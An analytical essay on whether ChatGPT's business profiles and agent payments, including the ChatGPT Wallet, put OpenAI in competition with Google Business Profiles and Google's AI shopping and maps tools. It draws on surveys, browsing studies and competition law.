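OpenAI, by contrast, started with payment. Instant Checkout, its experiment with purchases inside ChatGPT, ran from autumn 2025 to March 2026. *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that the process was prone to errors and that few sellers adopted it because OpenAI charged 4% of each sale. On a $110 pair of shoes, the fee would have been $4.40, or 40% of the profit for a shop that normally makes $11 on the pair.

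Since then, ChatGPT has mostly sent buyers to the seller's own website to pay, and Constantin reports that it still did so when Business Agents launched. Paying there is slower for the customer, who may have to create an account and type in a card number. But the seller pays no checkout fee to OpenAI, gets the customer's details, and can suggest other products.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was working on another way to pay. On 10 June, Visa announced that it was connecting its payment network to ChatGPT so that an AI agent could buy from potentially any seller that accepts Visa. At the launch event, Visa's Jack Forestell described a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150 and lets it find and buy a pair. Visa promised spending limits and approval steps, but neither company disclosed what customers or sellers would pay.

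On 10 November, Constantin said OpenAI was still building these payments. Three days later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with Visa, Mastercard and American Express.

The Wallet is for purchases by AI agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) makes it available first through dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who have an eligible American card. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes how a purchase works:

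1. The customer adds a card once.
2. The agent prepares the purchase, and the customer reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The customer approves it with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The seller charges the token, and the payment goes to the customer's real card.

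Neither the agent nor the seller receives the real card number. The seller controls its prices, deliveries, returns and customer service, and customers can still dispute a charge if, for example, a product is defective.

This is more cautious than Forestell's example because the customer has to approve every purchase. OpenAI expects customers will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, time or type of product.

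The seller's website also has to allow the agent. Shops use software to block automated visitors, and a fraud filter may reject a legitimate agent's payment because the agent doesn't behave like a human shopper. OpenAI has published guidance for sellers and is working with fraud-prevention companies to reduce such mistakes. Some sellers block agents on purpose. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent and that United Airlines announced restrictions on AI agents in the same week as the Wallet's launch.

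### Booking a haircut

Someone in Chicago who wants a haircut at 4 p.m. on Saturday can use Google's Ask Maps to find nearby salons that are free then. If the salon takes online bookings through one of Google's partners, the customer can book from Ask Maps. If it takes bookings only by phone, Google may be able to call the salon, but the customer may have to confirm the appointment. Google's role normally ends with the booking, and the customer pays at the salon.

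ChatGPT can recommend a few salons and describe what reviewers like about them. It may also give their opening hours, but it usually can't tell whether a salon has a free appointment at 4 p.m., because that information is in a booking calendar that an ordinary web search can't read. The salon can't yet have a Business Agent to answer the question either, so ChatGPT leaves the customer with a phone number or a link.

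A Pro subscriber could ask a dot to try the salon's booking page, and the Wallet might pay a deposit. But OpenAI's announcement is about purchases, so it would be unwise to rely on this for an important appointment.

Google's lead over ChatGPT is smaller in Leeds, where Ask Maps lacks the appointment feature. The customer has to open salons' Google profiles one at a time and look for a booking button, though Google still takes them one step further towards booking than ChatGPT does.

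### Buying running shoes

Suppose the same person wants waterproof running shoes for under $120 and finds a pair at $130. Google designed its AI checkout for this situation. As Google first described it in *Shop with AI Mode*, the customer chooses a size and colour, sets a maximum price and gets a notification when the price drops. The customer then confirms the details and taps "buy for me". Google puts the shoes in the cart on the shop's website and pays with Google Pay.

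This works only if the shop takes part. When Google launched the feature in November 2025, it named Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some sellers that use Shopify as participants, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). For other shops, Google only links to the product. A runner who needs shoes today might try the Google feature that phones local shops to check stock, but Google's examples are toys, electronics, and health and beauty products, so it may not cover shoes.

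ChatGPT can compare the shoes and, if the seller has a Business Agent, let the runner ask whether they are small for their size. Most people then have to pay on the shop's website, because only American Pro subscribers can use the Wallet. Those subscribers are only some of ChatGPT's paying users, who numbered nearly 100 million at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). About one in twelve weekly users is a paying user.

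If a runner has the Wallet, ChatGPT can handle the purchase through to payment, and the shop doesn't have to be a chosen partner. A dot can fill the cart, and the runner approves the total with a fingerprint. If the shop blocks AI agents, the runner has to buy the shoes on its website without the dot's help.

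## Does ChatGPT compete with Google Business Profiles?

Lacsina's claim that the launch put OpenAI in more direct competition with Google rests mainly on how similar the two profiles are. That isn't enough, since Google+ resembled Facebook and took little from it. Two services compete when one gains something at the other's expense, and ChatGPT could take three things from Google:

- **Customers' searches.** Someone who would have typed "dentist near me" into Google asks ChatGPT instead.
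- **Owners' time and data.** A café owner updates the Christmas hours in ChatGPT and never gets round to Google.
- **Advertising money.** A shop pays for its ChatGPT ads out of its Google budget.

A business can create a ChatGPT profile and keep its Google one. For example, a café owner could copy the same hours into both profiles in five minutes.

A full argument for rivalry needs four premises:

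1. Many people look for businesses in ChatGPT.
2. They do this instead of searching Google.
3. Owners will keep their ChatGPT profiles current.
4. Google can't easily match what ChatGPT offers.

Each premise may hold for commercial discovery and fail for local discovery, or the reverse.

### Premise 1: many people look for businesses in ChatGPT

OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users includes everyone who uses ChatGPT for any purpose, whether to reword emails or to find a plumber.

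A 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard gives a better idea of what people ask ChatGPT. It analyzes 1.5 million conversations from when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The summary *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts information-seeking at 21.3% of use, behind practical guidance and writing. The working paper calls information-seeking "a very close substitute for web search", as quoted in National Review.

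But the category also includes news, recipes and facts about people. Only about 2% of all messages were questions about products for sale, though with some 2.5 billion messages a day at the time, that would be around 50 million a day. The paper has no separate category for local businesses, so it doesn't show how many people asked for a dentist, for example.

In early November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer products, said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached about one-fifth of Google's volume, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. OpenAI counts only questions that trigger a web search, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), and Fry gave no source for Google's volume. If the figure is right, ChatGPT handles about one in six of the two services' combined searches. That total includes searches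 for things like football scores and election results, so the number of people looking for a business is still unknown.

Consumer surveys cover local businesses directly. The main ones come from companies that sell tools for managing local listings, so they have a reason to stress how many places an owner has to watch. BrightLocal's *Nearly Half of Consumers are Asking AI for Business Recommendations* covers a year of use, while Yext's *2026 Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026) covers a month. A later BrightLocal survey, reported in EMARKETER's *Google holds local search dominance as consumers compare sources before buying*, covers where people start their local searches.

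| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BrightLocal, early 2026 | 1,002 US adults | 45% had used AI for local recommendations in the past year; 31% had used ChatGPT |
| Yext, spring 2026 | 3,848 adults in five countries who search for local businesses | 44% had used AI for a local search in the past month; 28% start local searches in an AI tool |
| BrightLocal, July 2026, in EMARKETER | 1,227 US adults who had recently searched for a local business | 52% started on Google Search and 9% on Google Maps |

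The 45% figure overstates ChatGPT's audience because it includes people who used only Google's AI tools. It was 6% a year earlier, a jump so large that some of it may come from a change in how people understood the question. The figure also counts people who asked ChatGPT for a restaurant once the same as people who ask every week.

The figures on where people start their searches are more useful, and Google clearly leads in them. Yext let people choose several starting points, so its 28% isn't a share of all searches. But Yext found that more of the highest-earning fifth of Americans start with AI than with Google, which would matter to a business with wealthy customers, such as a cosmetic dentist. BrightLocal found that 64% of people aged 30 to 44 had asked AI for a local recommendation, compared with 24% of those over 60.

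The premise looks stronger for shopping. L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026) reports that stand-alone AI tools have overtaken search engines as the main place to start researching a purchase, based on an April 2026 survey of 2,650 American consumers. That result covers only people who use AI, so search engines could still lead among all shoppers. Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers use AI, and 35 of those start with it. If everyone else starts with a search engine, AI leads 35 to 25 among its users but trails 35 to 65 among all shoppers.

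Many people look for businesses in ChatGPT, at least occasionally. It is harder to find out what they would have done otherwise.

### Premise 2: this use replaces Google searches

Comparing ChatGPT's total searches with Google's can't show whether people are replacing Google with ChatGPT, because both totals could be growing. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people before and after they start using ChatGPT.

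*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) compares 1,008 American households that began using ChatGPT regularly with households that would begin later. It uses desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. For the first four weeks, the new users searched Google, Bing and Yahoo more than before. By weeks 20 to 30, their searches had fallen by about 39%. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the fall, because households choose when to start using it. Someone looking for a job, for example, might start using ChatGPT and later search the web less because they had found one.

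Shi and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI gave web search to people who used ChatGPT without an account. Those people hadn't chosen the date, so the researchers could compare them with existing users of Google's Gemini. The ChatGPT households used ChatGPT more after the change, but the number of searches they made on ordinary search engines did not detectably change overall. Households that had previously searched little, however, made 3.71 fewer searches a week, a drop of 35.8%, while there was no clear fall among heavy searchers.

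One possible reason is that the light searchers' searches had led more often to software tools and brands' online shops, while the heavy searchers' had led more often to social media and adult sites. ChatGPT can answer a question about a toothbrush, but it can't replace a visit to a social network. Visits from search engines to brands' sites fell after the change, which fits the idea that ChatGPT replaces some commercial searches, although the statistical evidence for the fall is weak.

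The study provides little evidence about local searches because it covers only desktop computers, and 73% of local searches start on a phone, according to EMARKETER.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes an earlier study by Padilla and colleagues that followed 2,041 Americans who took up AI chatbots in the tools' first year. Their use of search engines hardly changed for about five months and then fell by 21.7%. Searches with question words such as "how" and "which" fell sharply, but searches for a website by name held steady. A patient who followed this pattern would stop asking Google which dentist is good with nervous patients, but would still use it to find the practice by name.

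Researchers disagree about whether AI replaces search. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) contrasts Padilla's result with one by Gholami and colleagues, who found that people visited more websites after they started using AI. Both results could be right at different times, since Shi and colleagues found that searches rose at first and fell months later.

Total search counts are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT is drawing users away from Google. MarTech's *Google searches per U.S. user down nearly 20%* reports that Google desktop searches per American user fell by nearly 20% in a year, based on data from the analytics companies Datos and SparkToro. The companies name AI answers and instant results as the likely cause. But those include Google's own AI Overviews, so users may skip a follow-up search without leaving Google.

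Datos and SparkToro also measured searches across many kinds of website, including shops and social networks. PPC Land reported that Google had 73.7% of desktop searches and that the share it lost went mainly to Amazon, Bing, YouTube and smaller sites. ChatGPT's share fell slightly, even though its volume grew. More recently, ChatGPT's share of desktop users in the EU and Britain fell by at least four percentage points, according to Search Engine Journal.

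These figures are hard to reconcile with Fry's. One-fifth of 73.7% would give ChatGPT about 15% of all desktop searches. Traditional search engines together had about 80%, leaving only about 5% for Amazon, YouTube, all social networks and all other AI tools. OpenAI may be counting differently, or ChatGPT may have grown a lot since the panel data was collected. That data also leaves out phones. Until OpenAI explains its comparison, the one-fifth figure is a weak basis for any conclusion about Google's losses.

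For local searches, surveys suggest that most people add ChatGPT to Google. In BrightLocal's July survey, 71% had used Google at some point in their latest local search, about the same as a year before. Of those who started with AI, 43% checked details on Google and only 2% relied on AI alone. Yext found similar habits, with 53% of AI users going on to Google or Bing after a recommendation. Google has lost some ground as a place to read reviews, however. Murphy (2026), in *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026*, reports that the share of people who use it for this fell from 83% to 71% in a year. (The two figures of 71% are a coincidence. They come from different questions.)

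Google could keep most of the local traffic but have less influence over which business wins a new customer. A patient who typed "dentist Leeds" into Google used to choose from the practices it listed. If the patient now gets three names from ChatGPT and looks up each one on Google, Google handles three searches instead of one, but ChatGPT has decided which practices the patient considers. Near Media's *Start with Google, Alexa+ Local, SEO v. AEO, Local AI Varies* describes this split, in which AI often supplies the "shortlist" and Google supplies the reviews, directions and contact details.

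Google's advertising depends partly on that influence, because a plumber buys an ad beside results for "emergency plumber" to get onto the shortlist. So far there is little sign that ChatGPT has hurt this business. The number of search ads people saw held steady in Padilla's data, though the data are from 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's ad revenue, at an annual rate of $1 billion, is less than half a percent of the more than $260 billion that Google earned from ads in 2024. Some of that $1 billion may have come from social media budgets.

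### Premise 3: owners will keep their profiles current

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a count of claimed profiles, and a figure from the first month would mostly reflect curiosity. The history of Google's listings is a better guide. Murphy cites BrightLocal research in which only 35% of small and medium-sized businesses had a Google Business Profile, more than sixteen years after owners could first claim a page. Some of the others sell only online and aren't eligible, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 65%. If so many owners don't have a profile on the most popular search engine, OpenAI can't count on them to maintain one on ChatGPT.

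Owners who have a Google listing seem to keep it up to date. BrightLocal's *Local SEO Statistics* reports that 30% had updated theirs in the past week. But owners who answer surveys about local marketing are probably more interested in it than most.

Claiming a profile costs little, as Neely argues, but it does take time. Suppose a plumber spends two hours on the claim and the identity check, then ten minutes a month on updates. That is four hours in the first year, or $200 if the plumber values an hour at $50. At a profit of $100 a job, the profile has to bring in two extra jobs to cover that. This seems achievable in a city where people ask ChatGPT for plumbers, but a plumber in a small town where nobody does could reasonably wait a year.

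Online sellers can keep their information current more easily than cafés can. A shop that already produces a product feed for Merchant Center can probably adapt it for ChatGPT, and its stock system will then update the feed. A café has to change its hours by hand, and many owners will remember to do so only after a customer complains. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for commercial discovery.

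Google loses little even if owners keep both profiles current. EMARKETER advises businesses to treat their Google Business Profile as the authoritative record and make every other listing match it. An owner who follows this advice updates Google first and then copies the changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI and Google would compete more for data if owners gave OpenAI something that Google couldn't get. The guidelines a shop writes for its Business Agent might be an early example, although the shop could paste most of that text into Google's version.

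### Premise 4: Google can't easily match the offer

Google has already matched much of it with AI Mode and Ask Maps. OpenAI would find it harder to match Google's reviews and navigation.

Reviews are difficult to build up because customers want many of them, including recent ones. Murphy found that 47% of consumers won't use a business with fewer than 20 reviews, and that 74% look for reviews from the last three months. OpenAI would need a steady supply of new reviews for millions of businesses, or access to someone else's, so buying an old collection wouldn't be enough.

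It's unclear how much access ChatGPT has to Google's reviews. BrightLocal says it has none. A compilation by the agency Steady Demand (2026) includes a Local Falcon analysis of AI answers about 10,000 American restaurants, in which 48.6% of the citations led to Google listings. That seems to suggest some access, but the figure combines ChatGPT with Google's Gemini, which could account for nearly all of those citations. A link to a listing also doesn't prove that the AI system read the reviews on it.

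Google also benefits from its existing users. In 2024, it said that more than two billion people used Maps each month. Someone who chooses a restaurant in ChatGPT may well open Maps for directions, and will then see the restaurant's rating and photos, and perhaps a busier place next door.

Habits can change, however. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at Google's antitrust trial in 2023 that Bing had about 3% of the search market after more than a decade of effort, according to 凤凰网. If ChatGPT really handles a fifth of Google's volume, it has come much further than Bing in four years. Google has also had trouble getting people to use its own conversational search, AI Mode, regularly. According to Search Engine Journal, AI Mode's desktop use has levelled off at 0.13% of visits in the United States and 0.29% in the EU and Britain.

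Conversations with ChatGPT are most useful for decisions that take time. Someone who has spent a week discussing a new kitchen with ChatGPT can ask which ovens fit the space and the budget without explaining everything again. A map with opening hours is a quicker way to find a pharmacy that is open now. Google is therefore better suited to many local searches and ChatGPT to some purchases. Searches for wedding photographers and builders fall somewhere in between.

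In commercial discovery, though, OpenAI often competes with Merchant Center, Google's shopping ads and Amazon rather than with Google Business Profiles, because online-only sellers can claim a ChatGPT profile but not a Google one. This may well be a more serious contest for Google than the local one, but headlines about business profiles describe it badly.

### Competition rules that bind Google

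Competition law limits how Google can use its advantages. The European Union's Digital Markets Act applies to large companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Google. It forbids them to rank their own services above similar services from other companies. This affects local results because Google's listings compete for space with directories such as Yelp and Tripadvisor.

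To comply with the Act, Google removed some links from Search to Maps in Europe in 2024 and gave directories and comparison sites more space in its results. European customers may therefore need an extra step to get from a search result to a map, which makes Google's combination of products slightly less convenient there. In March 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Google still favoured its own services, including those for shopping and hotels. The Act doesn't stop Google from adding AI conversation to Maps.

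ChatGPT falls under a different European law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" under that act on 31 August 2026, as Shi and colleagues note. The act requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, but it doesn't forbid OpenAI to favour its own services. That ban would aponly if the Commission designated OpenAI a gatekeeper for ChatGPT under the Digital Markets Act. Being classed as a search engine may help OpenAI, because the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share some search data with competing search engines on fair terms.

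In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has found that Google has "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in an important digital market. On 3 June 2026, it ordered Google to credit publishers with clear links in AI answers and to let them keep their content out of Google Search's AI features, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Google has up to nine months to comply. The order should help a magazine that publishes a list of Leeds cafés more than the cafés themselves.

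In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The remedies he ordered in September 2025 ban exclusive distribution deals for Google's search and AI products and require Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. The data could improve ChatGPT's answers if OpenAI qualifies. But the remedies don't set rules for how Google ranks local businesses. Yelp sued Google separately in August 2024, claiming that Google favours its own local listings.

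These rules may make it easier for ChatGPT to compete, especially in search data, but they leave Google with its reviews and its maps.

### The profiles as complements

ChatGPT and Google Business Profiles could be complements, meaning that using one makes the other more useful. For example, ChatGPT might suggest three restaurants, and a customer might then check the restaurants' Google profiles for reviews and directions. In that case, more use of ChatGPT could bring a good restaurant more visits to its Google profile. Gartner (2026) concluded that AI tools complement a research process that still relies heavily on Google, although its survey of 377 Americans dates from mid-2025.

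The surveys support this reading for local discovery, since so many people say they check AI recommendations on Google. But these are self-reports, and people may check less as they come to trust the answers. Yext found that 60% of AI users trusted local recommendations more than they had a year earlier. Padilla's chatbot users also took about five months to cut back on searching, so the habits new users report in a survey could change as they learn to use chatbots.

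All of this evidence also predates the November launch. It shows how people use ChatGPT, but not whether a profile changes what they do next. A profile that gives the right phone number and opening hours might remove one reason to open Google.

OpenAI could make it easy to test whether the two compete by urging cafés in a random half of US cities to claim their ChatGPT profiles. Researchers could then compare cafés in those cities with cafés in the others, using Google's performance figures on each café's direction requests and the searches that led people to its Google profile.

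Suppose the average café gets 100 direction requests a week from Google, and ChatGPT starts sending it 20 customers. If direction requests stay near 100 or rise, the profiles are probably complements. If they fall to 80 while requests for cafés elsewhere stay at 100, ChatGPT is probably replacing Google for those customers.

The researchers should also count searches for a café's name separately from searches such as "coffee near me". If name searches rise and "coffee near me" searches fall, customers are making their shortlist in ChatGPT and then looking up those cafés on Google. Café owners would then have good reason to keep both profiles accurate, and Google should worry even if its total number of searches hadn't fallen.
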